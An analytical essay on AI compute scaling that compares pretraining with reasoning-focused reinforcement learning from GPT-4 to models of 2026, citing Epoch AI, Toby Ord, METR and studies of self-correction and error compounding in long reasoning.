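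You also thought people had unrealistic expectations about the pace. OpenAI's earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more computing power than the last. Repeating that increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, and even a three-year cycle would require nearly fivefold growth. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years if the largest run always gets the same share of the chips. Counting from GPT-4's release, that would be the middle of 2026. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed land regulation, energy production and construction time as reasons the number of chips could not grow much faster.

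### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch gave no total for GPT-5 and described the exact numbers as uncertain.

Epoch's explanation starts with how little compute developers had used for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until about September 2024, most models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch illustrates this with GPT-4.5, using costs of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch argues that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

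Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. A developer could then match the $202 million model for about $22 million. Epoch warns that the estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a much smaller saving would have appealed to a company short of chips.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write out many attempts at problems, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more training problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. The cost of running a larger model may also have mattered, though OpenAI could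 have reduced it by distilling the large model into a smaller one.

These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Nesov was less sure that GPT-5's final run was cheap. He agreed that the model was probably small, but a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of text. As a possibility rather than an estimate, he described a case in which pretraining took 175 million H100-hours (2.3 months on 100,000 chips) and reinforcement learning took just as long. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, both would cost $700 million to $1 billion in total. By the formula above, the pretraining alone would use about 5e26 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, more than most estimates for GPT-4.5.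 I find Epoch's account more likely, but neither of them had a direct measurement.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, Nesov expected models trained with 2e26 to 6e26 FLOP to appear very soon and become ubiquitous during 2025. They did appear soon. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP, with an estimate of 4.6e26. Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025 at perhaps 1.5e26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative.

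The second part was too optimistic. In September 2025, Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Nesov later wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models to combine larger pretraining with up-to-date reasoning training. He estimated that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute and thought their developers had probably pretrained them on clusters of the size available in 2024.

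He had forecast that models in 2026 would take up to 5e27 FLOP, or 250 times GPT-4, and be trained on gigawatt systems. He has since moved this forecast back by about a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3e27 FLOP, trained on 300 megawatts of chips, and forecasts that the first models pretrained with a gigawatt will arrive in 2027. The chips were not far behind schedule. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, equivalent to one run of about 1.5e27 FLOP. But companies with a gigawatt or more in total did not use all of it for one model.

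Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on roughly 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run took place in Abilene and lasted 90 to 120 days.

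Assuming Nesov's figure for the speed of these chips and 40% utilisation, Astra's run would have used between 8e26 and 1e27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Across both formats, that is 40 to 100 times GPT-4's compute. The estimate relies on a newspaper's figure for the length of the run, and it is unclear how much of the run was pretraining. Still, Epoch was probably right about GPT-6. Josh You's expectation that no new pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027 may have been slightly too cautious.

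Going from GPT-4 to a run 40 to 100 times larger in three and a half years means growth of about 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year. That is close to the 3.55-fold a year that Nesov estimated for training systems, and much slower than the eight- to tenfold annual growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. So OpenAI's largest runs started growing again after GPT-5, but not at the earlier pace.

We can't check even this much for most closed models. Epoch's list has no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, and reasoning training breaks the usual relationship between the two. The method is also a poor test for a plateau, because it underestimates the compute of a large model that scores worse than expected. It gives only 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about three times the figure for GPT-4, although Epoch says elsewhere that GPT-4.5 was a much larger run.

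In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. A larger secret run could easily have happened by then. Epoch also notes that training compute is getting harder to define, because a developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one and could count the compute for both.

### Would developers have trained larger models if the returns were good?

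A company short of chips still has to decide how to use the ones it has. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than inference or final training runs. It could have used more of those chips for a larger base model. Its fleet grew more than fourfold in 2025, yet OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a model that probably took less compute. A sceptic can reasonably say that OpenAI had tried a tenfold increase in compute, disliked the result and decided to spend its money elsewhere.

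Part of the reply is that developers need the experiments to make a large run worthwhile. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before committing to a long and expensive run. xAI seems to have been less patient. It put more compute into Grok 4 than anyone was known to have used before, but the model was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4's performance supports the case for doing experiments first, as well as Ord's claim that the amount of pretraining no longer determines who has the best model.

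Larger pretraining runs could have been worth their cost and still have been a worse use of scarce chips than reasoning training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a Substack essay by tmychow, argues that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the pretraining trend implied, but that developers had found cheaper gains elsewhere. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected developers to put off larger pretraining runs until the returns from reasoning training slowed. Epoch estimated that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further increase would then be expensive too. At that point, a larger base model might again be the better use of chips.

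This reply partly supports the plateau view. If pretraining had still offered the largest gains per dollar, OpenAI would presumably have found the chips for it in 2025, as it had for GPT-4.5. So the chip shortage explains the pause in 2024 well, but the decision about GPT-5 depended at least as much on how pretraining compared with other ways to spend the money.

As more chips arrived, OpenAI trained Astra on its largest cluster yet, and Huang said that the next model would use 400,000 chips. Some of that compute may go to reinforcement learning, so cluster size alone does not prove that OpenAI had returned to larger base models. But OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the log-perplexity of the company's base models began to fall much faster in 2026, mostly because of long-term investments in research and compute. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As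 Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

The timing is roughly what Nesov and You would expect. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also doesn't separate the contribution of extra chips from that of better research. If most of the improvement came from better research, pretraining's recovery in 2026 had little to do with the supply of computing power.

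## The case that progress moved to reasoning training and longer inference

If OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, its products must have improved for some other reason. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further and argues that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of gains.

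Outsiders can't confirm that the base model stayed the same. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg call it very possible that o3 started from the newer GPT-4.1. But a somewhat better base model would not weaken the case much, because the largest jump came with o1.

### What OpenAI reported for o1 and o3

OpenAI compared o1 mainly with GPT-4o. The scores below are accuracies with one answer per question, except for the Codeforces ratings. The o1-preview column gives scores for the early version that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement.

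| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition for strong high-school students) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems, mostly easier) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (rating in programming contests) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were uneven. Within GPQA, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics but by only 8 in biology, probably because the biology questions depend more on knowing facts. When people compared anonymous answers, they preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

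OpenAI also reported scores when each model's most common answer out of 64 attempts was used for each AIME problem. GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1's rose from 74.4% to 83.3%. So using more computation on each problem, at least in this simple way, would not have brought GPT-4o anywhere near o1.

Repeated attempts can help much more when there is a reliable way to pick out the good ones. OpenAI gave o1 further training in programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

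Two charts in the announcement plotted o1's AIME accuracy against compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. Both showed compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points on each lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes.

*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, for o3, OpenAI increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. It also reports that o3 did better than o1 at the same cost and speed, and that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in its work on difficult practical tasks. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines a chart from the launch video that covers the training of o1 and o3. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 26% to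 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

### The pace of improvement since 2024

AIME is one exam with 15 problems, and developers had good reason to train for it. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The table gives Epoch's scores for four OpenAI models and the yearly pace calculated from them.

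| Model | Release | Index | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 18 |

The third row is the best evidence for this account of progress. OpenAI's scores rose faster between o1 and GPT-5.2 than between GPT-4 and o1, with little help from pretraining. The last row fits the account less well, because the fastest gains came after pretraining started improving again. OpenAI credits a better base model for its recent results in mathematics, which it says began after it upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz replies that everything was improving at once, so the timing doesn't establish the cause.

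We shouldn't rely too heavily on these differences. Epoch's scores shift by a few tenths of a point between editions, and nobody knows whether a point measures the same amount of progress at 130 as at 160. The dates also match only roughly, since April 2024 was five months before o1's release. However, a later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives a similar pace of 14 points a year from September 2024.

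METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

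The size of this acceleration is uncertain. Epoch found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024, and in March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. METR's test also can't reliably measure the newest models. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. We can't tell from such a lower bound whether the trend sped up or slowed down in 2026.

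### How much of the gain comes from longer traces

Reasoning training can improve a model's answers at a given length of reasoning, and it can teach the model to make use of longer reasoning. The distinction matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Ord tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer inference using models from Anthropic. He assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model, had started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch had tested Claude 3.7 with different limits on the length of its reasoning, so he could draw a trend line of score against tokens. The gap between the older model's score and that line at the same number of tokens gives the benefit of training. The rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

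| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's thirtyfold figure for trace length applies to MATH level 5, the hardest problems in that set. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, reasoning training would account for even less of the improvement at equal trace length.

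Ho and Berg had used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split. They measured improvements by the extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within a family of models, read off the compute needed to match the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute used to pretrain the original model. For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA, the ratio was about 9. Their central estimate across models was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch used this central estimate as the tenfold saving in its explanation of GPT-5.

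To divide this gain between training and longer reasoning, Ho and Berg looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. That version achieved about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so they attributed half to training. If the total gain is tenfold, training and longer reasoning each contribute a factor of about three.

Most of the disagreement comes from what counts as longer inference. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ho and Berg noted this as a source of uncertainty but still attributed the whole improvement to training, whereas Ord attributed the part due to the extra tokens to inference. Ord's approach is better for working out how much a gain costs to use. Even with the same accounting, the two results would not match exactly, because one is measured in percentage points and the other in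 equivalent compute.

Ord's percentages show how much of the benefit a developer has to keep paying for. They don't mean that Anthropic could have had 82% of the gain on MATH just by letting the older model write for longer, without reasoning training. GPT-4o's small improvement from 64 attempts suggests otherwise, and Ord himself thinks reinforcement learning "unlocked" the longer traces.

Another objection is that long traces are also an investment, since a company may pay for some expensive reasoning once and get part of the benefit in every later model. *OpenAI o1*, an online primer on the model, describes how a trace that reaches a correct answer can become a training example for the next model, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by learning from its own searches. Developers already do this. Ho and Berg mention that DeepSeek partly trained its V3 model on the output of an early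 version of its reasoning model R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini.

This weakens Ord's argument about cost, but the argument still partly holds. Phi-4-reasoning learned from another model's traces, yet it still writes around 10,000 tokens per answer, according to Epoch AI's rough reading of Microsoft's report. Its training passed on the ability to use a long trace, but users still have to pay for the tokens.

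Falling prices help more directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be offset in about one and a half to two years. Some of the decline comes from better algorithms, though, which may include models that need fewer tokens, so the price per token may not be falling as fast.

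### Trading training for inference

Ord also used o1's charts to estimate how much further each kind of scaling could go. Each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. With a hundred times as much inference, o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 on another version of the exam and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that some models' scores level off earlier on some tests.

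Using a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much for inference. As a rule of thumb, ten times more reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as three times more inference.

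The comparison of o1 with o3 supports this. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 on tests of science and software engineering, again with about a third of the tokens. This comparison is weaker support because OpenAI did not publish how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. Ord says only that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

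These multiples don't show how much the compute costs. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *o1: a technical primer* warns that the compute axes on o1's two charts probably cover very different absolute amounts, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run but not on answering a question. A thousandfold increase in training compute can be cheap if it starts from almost nothing, and for a popular model it may cost less than tripling the length of every answer.

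Part of the shallow slope may also come from reasoning traces, which tend to get longer as reinforcement learning proceeds. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. Ord accepts this as part of the explanation. If it is right, developers might get more improvement from the same compute by controlling the length of traces or finding better problems, and the rule of thumb need not hold for future models.

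The rule must also break down at the extremes. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, tripling its inference compute can't replace further training. Exchange rates measured in the middle of a benchmark's range leave out these problems, which are often the ones that matter most for new abilities.

Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next deserves more caution than his other figures. He combined his own exchange rate with two earlier studies, which had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. One of those studies used board games, and his exchange rate depends on an exam with 15 problems. The true multiple could easily be much smaller and still be too large to afford.

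### When reasoning training costs as much as pretraining

Reinforcement learning improved models inefficiently for the compute it used, but it was worth scaling at first because developers had used so little of it that even large relative increases added little to total training compute. The table shows how each tenfold increase affects that total, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
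|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two steps to illustrate how much training compute OpenAI may have added to go from o1 to o3. If so, OpenAI raised its training compute by 9% and got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes training runs several times larger, and developers run into the chip shortage that held back base models in 2024.

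Epoch AI had anticipated this slowdown in May 2025. Comparing o1 with o3, it estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months. That pace could not last once reasoning training made up a large share of total training compute, which was growing only about fourfold a year.

It was hard to know how much further reasoning training could be scaled up. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek had used about 6e23 FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, costing around $1 million, while the largest training runs exceeded 1e26. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, a run of R1's size would reach that scale in 7 to 11 months. Epoch expected reasoning training to catch up by 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year, like the rest of training compute. On Ord's slope, that would add about 10 percentage points a year on a test like AIME, whereas developers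 had been gaining about 16 points every few months from tenfold increases.

Estimates of the ratio vary even for DeepSeek, which published unusually detailed reports. Epoch's figure for R1 is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model, based on 100,000 GPU-hours. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning, but both had first been trained on traces from other companies' models. A low ratio therefore doesn't show how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

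Grok 4 seems to have been the first frontier model to use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. xAI's launch video in July 2025 included a chart with bars of about equal size for the two. In November 2025, Ord, judging from outside the companies, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning from increasing reinforcement learning by a further 10 or 100 times, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". For Astra, a year later, the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is unclear.

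Chips are one limit, but Epoch warned that developers might also struggle to find or write enough suitably difficult problems with answers that a program can check.

Outside mathematics and coding, answers are harder to check and the gains have so far been smaller. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks where they could compare pairs of models. These included GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. They add that benchmarks are mostly closed questions with easily verified answers, so tasks that reasoning doesn't improve may make up a larger share of real work.

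### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

Rising cost would slow reasoning training even if the straight lines on o1's charts continued. They can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and there is evidence that they bend earlier. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how a model's pass rate changes with the compute used for reinforcement learning. They fitted this formula:

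R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, R0 the pass rate at the start, and C the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B equal to 1, a model has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. Around the middle, the curve looks much like the straight lines for o1 and o3, because each tenfold increase brings a large and nearly constant improvement. The increase from ten to a hundred times M brings 8% of the total gain and the next tenfold increase less than 1%, so a developer who had seen only the middle of the curve would have little warning of the slowdown.

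Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them for testing. For their longest run, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. The ceiling for their best method was a pass rate of about 61%.

Different training methods had different ceilings, and a method that looked better early in training could end up worse. Calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

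A larger model also had a higher performance ceiling. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, the larger model in these experiments overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

These ceilings apply to a fixed model trained repeatedly on the same set of problems, and fresh problems might raise them. The experiments were also tiny by the standards of frontier companies. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on chips faster than xAI's, and the 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4 could do the same work in an hour or two. It is reasonable to expect larger runs to saturate too, but nobody outside the companies can say how much compute it would take to reach that point.

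Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give some reason to doubt that early training can show whether progress will level off. They studied a mathematical model of reinforcement learning in which a network first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Over limited stretches of training, the network's progress can look like either an S-shaped curve with a ceiling or a straight line on a logarithmic axis. When they fitted both kinds of curve to real training runs, the accuracy of the predictions depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

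They also found that gains in the subject a model was trained on didn't reliably carry over to others. Training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems made a Qwen model and a Gemma model better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but didn't help on every other task. If frontier models behave similarly, developers would have to train them for each field separately, which makes a plateau in the value of reasoning training more likely.

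During such a second plateau, unlike the one Ord sees in pretraining, developers could still buy better answers by letting models reason for longer. But the expense would recur with every use, and Ord doubts that most customers would pay a hundred times more per question. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger base model raised the ceiling, which gives developers a further reason to return to pretraining when the gains from reasoning training slow, as McGrew expected them to.

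## Why GPT-4-level models failed at long reasoning before o1

If o1's base model was about as large as GPT-4, as Nesov assumed, then a model of that size could learn to reason over thousands of tokens. Yet nobody had managed to get GPT-4 to do this by prompting alone. Researchers measured how much it helped to tell the model to think step by step, check its work or try again. Short reasoning traces helped a good deal, but in longer ones models carried early mistakes forward, and asking them to look for the mistakes often made their answers worse.

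### Tests from 2023 and 2024

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, then twice told them to review their answer for problems and answer again. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process whenever GPT-4 was right, so it could only revise its mistakes.

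| Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests. On the mathematics test, it got 191 right at first and 183 after one review, so it changed at least eight right answers into wrong ones. When it could revise only its mistakes, it got 195 right, so it fixed four of its nine errors. At that rate, a review of all its answers would lower its score if it spoiled more than four of the 191 right ones, or about 2%. A model that is better at a task has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so it has to review more accurately to improve its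 score.

With samples this small, some of the decline could be chance. But GPT-3.5 was run on the full tests, and its accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA after two reviews. Huang and colleagues tried three different review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, and none raised its score. They concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Extra computation helped more when it went into separate attempts than when it went into debate between copies of the model. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% when the experimenters took the most common of nine answers. With debate, which also used nine responses, accuracy was only 83.0%.

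*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied models' intermediate steps as well as their final answers. Its three tasks each combined many simple operations: long multiplication, a logic puzzle about the occupants of a row of houses, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. Worked examples with every step written out helped on small problems but not on larger ones.

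They then checked each intermediate result. Some were wrong because the model had made a new mistake, and others because it had correctly processed a wrong number from an earlier step. Nearly all of GPT-4's early results in a computation were correct, but very few of its late ones were. Inherited errors usually outnumbered new ones. So GPT-4 could do most of the individual steps, but it rarely detected errors in the earlier results it used.

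Training on the task didn't solve the problem. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on the written-out steps gave the same result. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than learning a general procedure.

Planning tests are especially useful because researchers ran o1 on the same problems soon after its release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used Blocksworld, in which a model must rearrange stacks of blocks one move at a time. The 600 standard problems have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems with the usual words replaced by unrelated ones.

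| Test, without a worked example | GPT-4 | Best model before o1 (Llama 3.1 405B) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 35% | 63% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2% | 0.8% | 53% |

GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 disguised problems. When the prompt explained how to translate the words back, it still solved only 10%. It is hard to attribute these failures to vocabulary alone, since GPT-4 was good at translating between equivalent descriptions and solved about a third of the undisguised problems.

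A separate checker could make up for much of this weakness. Researchers had already solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems by running a language model in a loop with a program that rejected faulty plans. As in the GSM8K experiment with known answers, the model did much better when something else decided which attempts were wrong.

Even o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 problems so that no plan could work, it identified 27 as unsolvable and gave a full, impossible plan for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) similarly calls reasoning models significantly better than their predecessors at proposing plans, but still fallible.

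### How errors compound

Part of the difficulty with long reasoning is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is p^n. The chance falls to one half after

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A model that can find and fix its mistakes gets the same benefit without making fewer of them. If it errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten before going on, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind.

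| Accuracy per step | Errors repaired | Accuracy after repair | Steps until the chance of success is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% | 7 |
| 99% | none | 99% | 69 |
| 99% | half | 99.5% | 138 |
| 99% | nine in ten | 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.9% | none | 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.9% | nine in ten | 99.99% | 6,931 |

Repair works this well only if the model leaves its correct steps alone. If it repairs nine errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in a hundred, its error rate after checking is 1.09%. It then reaches only 63 steps, fewer than if it had never checked. GPT-4 had this problem when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its answers.

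Dziri and colleagues also worked out what happens if a model can recover from a mistake later on. Let e be the chance of going wrong at each step and c the chance of getting back on track from a wrong state. The probability s of being in a correct state then changes as follows:

s(next) = (1 − e) × s + c × (1 − s)

Over a long computation, the probability s that the current result is correct settles at c/(c + e), where e is the chance that a step turns a correct result into a wrong one and c is the chance that a step corrects a wrong one. Dziri and colleagues argued that c would normally be tiny, because a model working from a wrong number would reach the right result only by luck. If e is 1% and c is 0.01%, only about 1% of long computations end correctly. They saw this as a possible fundamental limit on language models. But if a model learns to look for its mistakes and c rises to 9%, s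 settles at 90%. The formula therefore explains well why models without this skill fail, but it doesn't show that models can't learn it.

Real errors cluster in harder problems, so they are not independent. A model that never erred on half of its problems and got 98% of steps right on the other half would have an average accuracy of 99%. After 693 steps it would still have a 50% chance of success, whereas a model with 99% accuracy on every problem would have a 0.1% chance. A model can also make a mistake and still reach the right answer. After GPT-3 was trained on smaller multiplications, it was tested on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, and 82% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working, probably because it had partly memorised the results.

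Assuming a constant accuracy per step can also be too optimistic. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems. Even in the worst case, where all of these needed only two steps and all of the larger problems needed 40, this assumption would predict a score of 64% on the larger set. o1-preview scored 24%, so each step was evidently harder in the larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of o1-preview's reasoning, which could have lowered the score.

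### Models that see their own mistakes

Errors may also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it is given one word and must look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

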